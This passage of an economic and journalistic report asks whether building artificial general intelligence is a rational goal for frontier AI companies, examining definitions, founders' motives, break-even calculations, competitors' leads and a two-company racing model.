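# Is artificial general intelligence a rational goal for companies, and what moves the people who pursue it?

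## What the companies say they are building, and who calls it a god

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, say they aim to build both. The main ones in this report are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023.

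Some of the people in charge also say that success could be a disaster. Asked in 2023 whether AGI could destroy humanity, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* pairs that remark with an earlier one, in which he expected AI to "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", with great companies along the way. They keep building it anyway, which raises the questions of whether the goal is rational, for whom, and what they want from it.

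### Definitions that do not match

The most quoted definition is in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures AI by paid work and requires it to do better than people, not just match them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a looser version of the same mission statement, describing "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" without mentioning work or money.

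Google DeepMind sets a lower bar and does not mention the market. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the vendors' wordings and quotes Google's as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, describes the common view of AGI as matching human performance at *all* tasks, which is much harder than matching it at most.

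Anthropic's leaders avoid the term "artificial general intelligence". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has "always disliked" it, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About*. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to carry out long tasks alone and running in millions of copies at once. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, prefers "transformative AI". Fletcher and Khan describe his test for it, which an AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann would consider AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money in them.

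Meta calls what it is building superintelligence, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving." The Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* defines the term as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. The definition is the news site's, not Meta's, but Wang's own description comes close. He wrote that AI could become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", and warned in the same post that people might lose control of it.

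In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *AI is like fake news* quotes the order's definition, which points to the existing legal definition of AI. In American official documents, the term could therefore now refer to software as ordinary as a spam filter.

One machine could satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. Fletcher and Khan observe that none of the vendors says whether the benchmark is the best human at each task, an average one, or one picked at random. Beating humans at one narrow task does not count, since search engines have recalled facts better than anyone for a decade or more and nobody calls them AGI. Academic definitions differ further. The researcher François Chollet treats intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so he would not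 consider a model very intelligent if it performed well only because its makers bought enormous amounts of training data, though an employer paying for the finished work would not care how the model learned to do it.

Fletcher and Khan call the vendors' definitions of AGI political instruments, because each one steers attention toward certain capabilities and helps to legitimise a business model. This criticism fits OpenAI best, since a system that met its charter's standard would, almost by definition, be one that firms would pay for in place of staff. According to leaked documents, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft also tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The criticism is weaker for Google DeepMind, whose definition has no financial criterion.

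The term AGI has lost some favour with the people who made it famous. Altman said in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term", Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei has called it "outdated", and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, spoke of "hypnosis". Gizmodo's explanation is that the industry has noticed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, cannot reach AGI. Daniela Amodei's remarks suggest nearly the opposite, that models have already reached the threshold for some kinds of work, since she has compared Claude's coding to that of Anthropic's top engineers. The term remains in OpenAI's mission, which Altman (2026) restated in April in *Our principles* as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

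### From one laboratory to an industry

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit with the same objective in 2015. Their private letters show that they did so partly because they were worried about Google. According to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, Altman said he was pursuing AGI because it would bring abundance and be "broadly beneficial", while Hassabis said it would cure cancer and solve climate change.

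Dario and Daniela Amodei worked on OpenAI's GPT models, but they came to think the company was reckless and left to start Anthropic. Musk set up xAI after falling out with OpenAI. In *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing to create a*, Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and competing to build a safe superintelligence before that happened. Wang joined Meta in 2025. According to a *New York Times* history listed in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, the people most afraid of AI decided that they should be the ones to build it.

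In her March 2025 column *Tech giants need to stop racing to build AI gods*, Olson thinks the altruism has since fallen away. She notes that DeepMind replaced material on health and energy on its website with Google's products, and that OpenAI had taken roughly $13 billion from Microsoft. The website is weak evidence, because it shows what a company chooses to advertise. Hassabis also led the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has contributed to medical research. The Microsoft money matters more, because it gave Altman an investor to satisfy, whatever he had wanted in 2015.

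### Who talks of gods

One engineer outside the frontier companies did set out to build a god. Solon (2017) reported in *Deus ex machina* that Anthony Levandowski, formerly of Google and then at the centre of a lawsuit between Uber and Google's self-driving-car business, had registered a religious non-profit named Way of the Future to create a deity based on AI.

The "digital god" in stories about Google comes from Musk, who told Fox News in 2023 that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wanted one. The claim circulates in pieces such as The WinePress' *Google Founder And Silicon Valley Artificial Intelligence Engineers Admit ‘We’re Creating God’*, a partisan repost whose headline wrongly presents it as an admission by Page. It is Musk's account of Page's private views, given when Musk was about to launch a competing company. The engineer in the same headline, who told *Vanity Fair* "We're creating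 God", is unnamed.

Altman used the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" in an interview with the *Financial Times*, as Computing's *OpenAI's Altman seeks more funding from Microsoft for AGI* notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is magic intelligence in the sky* gives the longer quotation, in which Altman explained that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other offerings were only channels to "our one single product, which is intelligence". He was hoping for more money from Microsoft at the time. An Associated Press article in the National Catholic Reporter counts the phrase as religious language, but it doesn't mention a god and could as easily be a sales pitch for something that customers reach over the internet.

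People in the field do compare what they are building to a god, but they usually distance themselves from the comparison. Balwit (2026), in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, says that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody she has met means it literally. She is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, so she has a reason to play it down, but she also writes that a community of materialists has ended up inside something with "many of the working parts of a faith". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, calls the technology "godlike" as a warning.

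Some executives use religious language to criticize their competitors. The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying of unnamed people in the industry that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". He found their talk of "one true AI" a "pretty big turnoff", according to The Blaze's *Zuckerberg says AI rivals are trying to create 'God'*, though Meta's chief AI officer now announces superintelligence. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, who called the fascination with AGI "very religious" and said he was an atheist. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, conceded in Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says God AI could be on the horizon* that a "God AI" might come on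 "biblical scales" of time, but thought the idea unhelpful today.

The other descriptions of AI as a god, including the phrase "machine god", come from commentators. Olson opens her column by claiming that ChatGPT exists because Altman "wanted to build a god". The investor Bill Gurley accused Anthropic's leaders in 2026 of "midwifing" a deity, according to NDTV's *Anthropic thinks it's creating a god, say veteran investors*, but he was guessing at their state of mind. Douthat (2025) asked in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* podcast, whether humans would merge with "some kind of machine god", and he also used the phrase in the title of a column. A Gizmodo writer used "god-machine". Neither OpenAI's charter nor Altman's *Our principles* contains anything like "machine god", and no primary source shows a developer using it as a slogan. Critics may still be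 right that some builders feel a religious sort of awe, but they cannot cite the phrase as the builders' own admission.

### Rational by whose measure?

Economists call an action rational when it serves the actor's ends, given what the actor believes. Whether AGI is a rational goal therefore depends on whose ends count, and four standards apply.

The company's standard is expected profit, which is the chance of success times what the company could keep, minus the cost. The investors' standard is the return on the price they paid, which can be poor even when the company does well. Founders may have non-financial aims, such as curing disease, winning a place in history, or keeping the technology away from somebody they distrust. Society's standard is the effect on everyone, including people who never bought a share or used the product.

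Some invented numbers show how much the expected returns to a company, its investors and society can differ. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $200 billion. The company expects to gain $10 billion. Investors who pay the previous owners $15 billion for the company, and then fund the project, expect to lose $5 billion. Suppose also that success would give users $300 billion in benefits beyond what they pay, and that the project has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $5 trillion in damage to other people. Society's expected gains are $10 billion through the company and $30 billion through the users, but its expected loss from the damage is $50 billion. The project is therefore worth doing for the company even though it leaves society with an expected net loss of $10 billion. The possible damage would not deter shareholders much, because limited liability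 caps their loss at what they invested.

A founder in this example could rationally go ahead even if everyone else would lose, or stop even if going ahead would be profitable. The rational choice depends on what the founder wants and believes, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### Five motives, and how to tell them apart

A motive is why someone acts, an incentive is whatever rewards the act, and a justification is the reason the person gives. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that OpenAI does things that "look weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" (compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that AI runs on). His justification is a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". That may also be his motive. But he had an incentive too, because investors were rewarding growth, and he would have bought the same chips if he had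 only wanted to beat Google.

Five motives come up again and again in the arguments about these companies. Each leads to somewhat different expectations.

| Motive | What to expect if it dominates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the mission | The same views in private as in public; leaders who give up money or control when the mission requires it | Promises that lapse as soon as they cost something |
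| Profit | Effort follows paying customers; managers cut research with no route to revenue | Sustained spending with no plausible return |
| Power or status | Fights over control and credit; refusal to yield to any other project | Founders who give away votes, ownership or credit |
| Fundraising by hype | Grander claims before funding rounds, plainer ones where a false statement is a legal risk | The same claims in private, with no money to raise |
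| Fear of a rival | Spending and launches that track a competitor's; willingness to slow down if the rival verifiably does so too | Racing with no rival near, or refusing a pause that all sides could check |

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", according to book excerpts reported by Fortune (2025). He was talking to colleagues, not investors, so the remark is better evidence of what he believed than a keynote speech would be. Such belief is not necessarily benign. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises the argument of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of AGI to seven interlocking ideologies.

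Belief and the desire for power are hard to separate in a single person. Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, finds Hassabis uninterested in money or power "except as a means" to his scientific project. A project of this size, however, needs a great deal of both. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, is more suspicious. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that calling it inevitable leaves a small group to decide everyone's future.

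*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that warnings of extinction from AI are not a fundraising device. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind give such warnings, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the danger. If fear sold AI, the argument goes, those five companies should be using it too. But OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise outside money and the five do not, so the fundraising theory predicts much the same split. DeepMind fits that theory less well, because Google funds it and Hassabis warns anyway. Wang's 2026 post also blurs the division, since a senior Meta executive is now among those warning of the danger.

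People building AI often present their fear of a rival as a duty. The physicist Max Tegmark, in the collection in The Independent, mocks the four big American AI chiefs as prophets who all preach that the technology is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". Either a sincere person or someone who simply likes winning could hold that view.

These motives can coexist. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport accuses OpenAI of running reckless experiments for the sake of "summoning a digital God" and also mentions its interest in selling shares to the public. Motives can also differ within a company. A researcher may be there for the science, a finance director for the share sale and a founder for both.

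When people's statements are unreliable, economists can infer what they want from what they choose, especially when the choice requires a sacrifice. This method, called revealed preference, works less well when people's beliefs are also in doubt. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dario Amodei has a segment titled "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" It's a fair question, but a chief executive who holds back might privately doubt his own forecasts, or he might believe them and fear going bankrupt a year before AGI arrives, and his purchases would look the same in either case.

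A company's choices reveal most about its motives when different motives would lead to different choices, and OpenAI wrote one such choice into its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, the company promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A believer in the mission could keep that promise. Someone after profit or glory would look for a way out, and someone afraid of rivals would keep it only for a rival he trusted. Olson thinks it "looks like a pipe dream today". She may be right, but the clause is a poor test of sincerity because OpenAI judges for itself which projects are value-aligned, so it could avoid ever assisting a rival without breaking the promise.

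## When pursuing AGI pays for a single company

A company that judges AGI by expected profit can leave most of the harm to outsiders out of its calculation, so pursuing AGI becomes an ordinary investment decision.

### What the money might buy

The largest potential source of revenue from AGI is the world's wage bill. Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes building AGI, describes this commercial appeal more bluntly than the companies usually do. Ordinary software makes workers more productive, and customers will pay only a limited amount for that. AGI could replace workers one for one, and employers would pay thousands of dollars a year for each replacement. Labour costs are a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions of dollars a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put human wages at around $50 trillion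 a year when he interviewed Dario Amodei in February 2026.

No company could collect all of that. Much paid work is physical and would also need robots. If an AI did an accountant's job for a tenth of the salary, the employer would keep the other nine-tenths, and the AI's maker would still have to pay for chips and electricity out of its tenth.

A company can also sell products before it reaches AGI. In a made-up example Amodei gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion training the successor, so it loses money even though the first model was profitable. Patel replied that the company has to train the successor, because otherwise it would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins to a better model. Product sales therefore reduce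 the cost of pursuing AGI only while the company keeps spending on new models.

The other attraction is the option to stop. Suppose AGI would be worth $500 billion to a company, costs $100 billion to attempt and has a one-in-ten chance of working. Spending the $100 billion in one go loses $50 billion on average. Suppose instead that the company first spends $20 billion to find out whether its approach is promising. There is a one-in-four chance that it is, in which case spending the remaining $80 billion gives a 40% chance of success. Otherwise the company gives up. The overall odds are still one in ten, but the company now gains $10 billion on average, because three times out of four it saves the $80 billion. This works only if the managers would actually give up, and long contracts for data centres make that harder.

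### The break-even chance

Let C be the total cost of the attempt, R the profit from products sold along the way (before subtracting C), and V the total value that AGI would create for everyone. Let a be the share of V that the company could keep as profit, which economists call appropriability. If the chance of success is p, the company's expected gain is

p × a × V + R − C

Setting this to zero gives the chance at which the company breaks even:

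p = (C − R) / (aV)

Suppose pursuing AGI costs $100 billion and success would create $10 trillion in total value, a fifth of one year's wages by Patel's figure. A company that keeps 5% of that value would gain $500 billion, so it needs a 20% chance of success to break even. If it keeps only 1%, it would gain $100 billion and would have to be certain of success. With $80 billion of profit from products along the way, those thresholds fall to 4% and 20%.

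| Share kept (a) | Gain from success (aV) | Break-even chance with no product profit | Break-even chance with $80bn of product profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500bn | 20% | 4% |
| 2.2% | $220bn | 45% | 9% |
| 1% | $100bn | 100% | 20% |

All these amounts are present values, which matters if AGI is slow to arrive. For investors who want a 10% annual return, $500 billion in ten years is worth about $193 billion now, which raises the threshold from 20% to 52%.

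Public argument is mostly about the odds, p, but p is multiplied by the company's share, a, so an executive who overestimates a by a factor of two makes as large a mistake as one who doubles p. Product profit, R, has an even sharper effect when it is close to the cost, C. Raising R from $80 billion to $90 billion halves the first threshold, from 4% to 2%, and once R reaches C, the attempt pays even if AGI is impossible. A company in that position could justify its spending without believing in AGI, so the spending is poor evidence of belief.

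Breaking even is also too low a bar if the same money would earn more elsewhere. If $100 billion spent on narrow AI would earn a profit of $30 billion, AGI has to beat that, which raises the 20% threshold to 26%. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most firms would do better to hire people and buy technology that complements them. Narrow products are also easier to finish, because engineers can write a full set of tests for software that does a few tasks but not for software that should do anything.

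The same post points out that each doubling of a model's size improves it by less than the last. But it argues that a slightly better model might still earn far more, because in software the leading product can be vastly more profitable than the runner-up. That depends on whether customers will keep paying extra for the best model when a cheaper one is nearly as good.

### How much could the builder keep?

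Innovators have usually kept very little of the benefit from new technology. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, examined American business from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that most of the benefit went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2%. Innovators start with about 7% of the benefit, and their share then shrinks by roughly 20% a year, to about 2.3% after five years and below 1% after ten.

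Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on what he called the alchemist fallacy, the mistake of valuing an invention as if its maker could keep most of the benefit. In his illustration, productivity growth in the "new economy" jumps from 5% to 15% a year, which at first adds about $75 billion a year in benefits. If the companies could keep 90% of the benefits, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Scaling that down to a 2.2% share gives a rise of about $150 billion.

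The exact percentage is uncertain. A commentary on Econlib (2004) advised against treating it as precise, but called a low number unsurprising because total corporate profits were only 10 to 15 percent of GDP and much of that was the ordinary return on plant and equipment. The figure is also an average over all kinds of innovation, and some inventions are much harder to copy than others. But because it covers all innovators together, one AGI company that hoped to keep 5% would have to do more than twice as well as the average while sharing the market with several rivals.

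Those rivals include companies that give away open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that models cheaper than frontier AI could handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

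CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings* reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in early 2025 that AI would keep getting cheaper to use, making more uses feasible. Cheaper AI raises V, but it can also lower a. If the price of a task falls by 90%, customers have to buy ten times as much before the seller's revenue recovers.

The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the business is no longer winner-take-all and is now close to a commodity. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, presents a less gloomy outlook for the leaders. Prices do collapse once an open model can do a task, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people pay for those.

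Amodei expects the leading AI companies to stay profitable because there will be few of them. He compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies dominate because entry takes so much money and skill, and where profit margins are positive but not astronomical. He argued that AI models also differ from one another more than cloud services do, which gives customers a reason to choose between them. He cited the Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which each firm decides how much to supply given what the others supply. In its simplest form, with identical firms and straight-line demand, n firms together keep 2/(n + 2) of the benefit before fixed costs such as research. Three firms would keep 40% between them, or about 13% each. Four would keep about 8% each, and ten would keep less than 2% each.

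So the 5% in the example is plausible if the industry settles at a handful of firms, but far too high otherwise. Cournot's model fits best when capacity is scarce, as it is while everyone is short of chips. If firms with ample capacity sell near-identical products and compete on price, even two of them can push the price down to cost. A free model that is almost as good also limits what firms can charge, however few of them sell paid models.

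A government could also take much of the gain. According to Keep the Future Human, some military and intelligence leaders see AGI as possibly the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons. A state that held this view would be unlikely to leave the technology entirely to shareholders, and one facing mass unemployment would want to tax it. Officials could cap prices, nationalise the company or force it to license its model. They would have little reason to do any of this to a failed project, so the company's share probably shrinks as the value of AGI grows. If V were ten times larger but a were ten times smaller, the company would earn the same amount.

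### Is it worse to build too little or too much?

Executives often defend their AI budgets by saying that it would be worse to spend too little than too much. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked Pichai whether the industry might have too many data centres by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He said any excess equipment would have a long useful life and Alphabet could use it elsewhere.

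That is a sound argument for Alphabet, which has a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business that could use spare machines. If it could reuse half of a $100 billion investment, it would risk only $50 billion on AGI, and the 20% threshold would fall to 10%. A company with no other large business can't count on reusing its investment. Pichai also said on the same call that the models were all converging towards similar base capabilities, which makes being late look like less of a disadvantage.

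Mark Zuckerberg made a bolder version of the argument in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion" dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025). If Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and superintelligence proved possible in three, the company would be "out of position" on what he considered the most important technology in history. He did not deny that AI might be a bubble, but according to Fortune (2025), he saw missing out as a far greater risk than losing money in one.

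Zuckerberg gave no odds, but we can work out what they would have to be. Suppose building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence takes five years, and building late loses Meta L billion dollars if it takes three. Hurrying is then the better bet when the chance of the three-year case is above 200/(200 + L). That threshold is about 9% if being late would cost $2 trillion, and 50% if it would cost $200 billion. L depends on whether a latecomer can catch up, and Zuckerberg's remark was based on the assumption that it couldn't.

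His public numbers don't seem carefully calculated either. At a White House dinner that month, he said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief later said the figure covered all the company's planned US investment.

Amodei has explained why a firm believer in AGI might still limit spending on compute. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion, annualised, at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so Anthropic had to choose its 2027 compute long before it knew its 2027 revenue. Amodei said that if he committed to $1 trillion a year and revenue came to $800 billion,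 there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (also quoted in Fortune, 2026). Even fivefold annual growth would leave revenue of $250 billion against a bill of $1 trillion.

He was mainly unsure how quickly customers would adopt the technology. He put the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 95% or more, and had a 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. But he thought the trillions in revenue could arrive a year or two after that, or possibly five, because companies adopt new tools slowly and new drugs still have to go through trials and manufacturing. He also saw diminishing returns to research spending. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute would make the next model only 1.4 times bigger, and the same money might earn more if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

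Patel objected that real geniuses could start their own companies if existing ones were slow to hire them, and could work on improving AI. He said Amodei's caution fitted someone who thought the trillions were ten years away. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was building just what his forecast implied. He described capacity tripling each year to around 300 gigawatts in 2029, with each gigawatt costing perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year, but it is spread across all the companies, and any one of them can still go bankrupt.

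Because a company can go bankrupt, p should be the chance that it builds AGI before its money runs out. A company that collapses in 2027 gains nothing if AGI arrives in 2028. Buying more compute can make a company more likely to build AGI but less likely to survive long enough to profit from it. Amodei complained that some of his competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were buying compute because it sounded cool. He has an interest in making Anthropic look prudent, and rivals with other large sources of profit can survive a worse guess than Anthropic can.

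### When the prize swamps the odds

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely it is that God exists. The break-even formula has the same weakness, because a large enough V can bring the required chance of success as close to zero as anyone likes. If AGI were worth $1,000 trillion and the company kept 5%, a $100 billion attempt would break even at a 0.2% chance of success. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish 0.2% from 0.02%, so the decision would depend on the company's guess about how much AGI is worth.

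Most of the people running these companies aren't making that argument, because they don't think the odds are tiny. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within three years is making an ordinary bet, possibly on a bad estimate. The comparison with Pascal fits a person who accepts a sceptic's odds and says the money is worth spending anyway. Zuckerberg's remark comes closer to this than Amodei's, since it described an unequalled prize without giving a probability. Amodei chose not to buy most of the compute that someone following Pascal's reasoning would have wanted, though he also noted that the world couldn't have produced $10 trillion worth.

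One way to test the case for spending is to cut the assumed prize by a factor of ten. In the example with a 5% share and $80 billion of product profit, the cut raises the break-even chance from 4% to 40%, so the case depends heavily on the size of the prize, which nobody can check. If product profit covers the whole cost, the spending is no longer a wager and the cut makes no difference. The test therefore matters mainly for spending beyond what a company's products could earn back.

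There are also reasons to cap V. The size of the economy limits what anyone can pay for AI, and Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10% or 20% a year, not 300%. Pascal's wager faces the objection that many gods might exist, each of which might demand something different. Similarly, other long shots promise enormous rewards, and a company can't stake its whole budget on every one.

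### Does it pay to be first?

Zuckerberg's argument holds only if the first company to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. A first mover can win customers early and use the revenue to buy more compute, but a fast follower can avoid the leader's failed experiments and copy what worked.

So far, the leads have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI also found that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with the median model staying on top for about seven weeks. That is close to the two months of profit that Patel expected for a company that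 stopped training new models. But this median is for individual models, so a company that replaces its own leading model could stay ahead for longer.

Free models aren't far behind. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

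These measurements may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would be closer to eight. The post also notes that outside hosting services may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

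The four-month figure also predates Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Interconnects reported that the model ranked third on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Moonshot built it with far fewer resources than either company.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. They could invent better methods, but the leaders have more chips for experiments and can pay more for talent. They could also copy the leaders' methods, as several companies did within months of o1's release, but a new training run might take another three months, and the leaders can copy the followers' methods too.

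The most promising shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. Epoch's essay estimates that distillation could make a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Followers that want only a few narrow abilities can save much more compute.

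Investors and analysts disagree about how much followers owe to distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that every Western advance gives Chinese laboratories another model to learn from, and that distillation closes the last, expensive part of the gap to the frontier. Interconnects attributes at most a small part of Kimi K3 to distillation, which would mean that Moonshot is good at building models. A leader could respond to distillation by keeping its best model private and giving up the sales, but it could do much less about a competent rival.

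Compute seems to protect the richest companies as a group, since every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, but it doesn't protect them from one another. This fits Amodei's picture of a few profitable firms better than the idea of a single winner. A company trying to buy a lead also has to wait one or two years for a data centre, and the lead that the data centre helps produce may last only weeks.

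Following may even be a better investment than leading, though it depends on another company going first. If a follower could reach AGI for $10 billion and keep 1% of $10 trillion in value, it would break even at a 10% chance of success, compared with 20% for the leader.

### Could one lead become permanent?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might make the race to AGI end differently from the contests so far. The leader's AI would speed up its research, the research would produce better AI, and the next round would go faster still. Leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so their advantage could grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Epoch's April 2026 essay calls recursive self-improvement a wildcard. It describes the gains at that time as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and predicts that this will change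 within a few years.

Whether the lead becomes permanent depends on how soon rivals get similar AI. Suppose a rival is four months behind when AI doubles the leader's pace of research. If the rival's pace never changes, a year later it is sixteen months of ordinary progress behind, and the gap keeps growing. If the rival gets similar AI four months after the leader and doubles its pace too, it still matches each of the leader's advances four months later. The leader's product is further ahead than before during those four months, because they now contain eight months of ordinary progress.

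The leader would also be limited by compute. AI companies already spend most of theirs on experiments, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the chips. Patel suggested that self-improvement might even help the followers, because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which AGI would make abundant, and because new AI methods already spread faster than almost any other technology. Amodei partly agreed. He said that if AI models could build AI models, the ability might spread through the whole economy until there was "no moat around anything at all", though he placed that well after the first country of geniuses.

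A permanent lead wouldn't make the race more profitable for the average contestant. Suppose five equal companies each spend $100 billion on the $10 trillion prize. If they share the market and keep 5% each, they break even when AGI has a 20% chance of arriving. If one winner keeps 25% and the others get nothing, each company has a one-in-five chance of gaining five times as much if AGI arrives, so the threshold is still 20%. But a slightly bigger budget could then decide who wins, so each company has more reason to outspend the others.

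The winning company would also have to keep control of what it had built. A permanent lead in the world's most powerful technology would make it an obvious target for nationalisation. *Keep the Future Human* argues that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, in which case the company that built it might gain nothing.

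## Why racing can suit each company and harm everyone

A company that hurries towards AGI improves its own chance of winning, while most of the extra danger falls on people who have no say. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. Racing makes the problem worse because each company's haste gives the others a reason to hurry, and they can all end up with less than if they had all taken their time.

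### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two equal companies are racing to build AGI for a prize worth 100 (all the numbers here are invented). Each can be careful or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 2% if both are careful and 20% if both hurry. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 12%. After a disaster, nobody collects the prize and each company also loses an amount D, whoever caused it.

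A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance of no disaster times 100, minus the chance of disaster times D. A company that hurries alone has an 80% chance of winning and a 12% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is (0.8 × 0.88 × 100) − 0.12D = 70.4 − 0.12D.

| What the two companies do | Payoff to the company | D = 0 | D = 250 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
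| Both are careful | 49 − 0.02D | 49 | 44 | 43 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 70.4 − 0.12D | 70.4 | 40.4 | 34.4 |
| Both hurry | 40 − 0.2D | 40 | −10 | −20 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | 17.6 − 0.12D | 17.6 | −12.4 | −18.4 |

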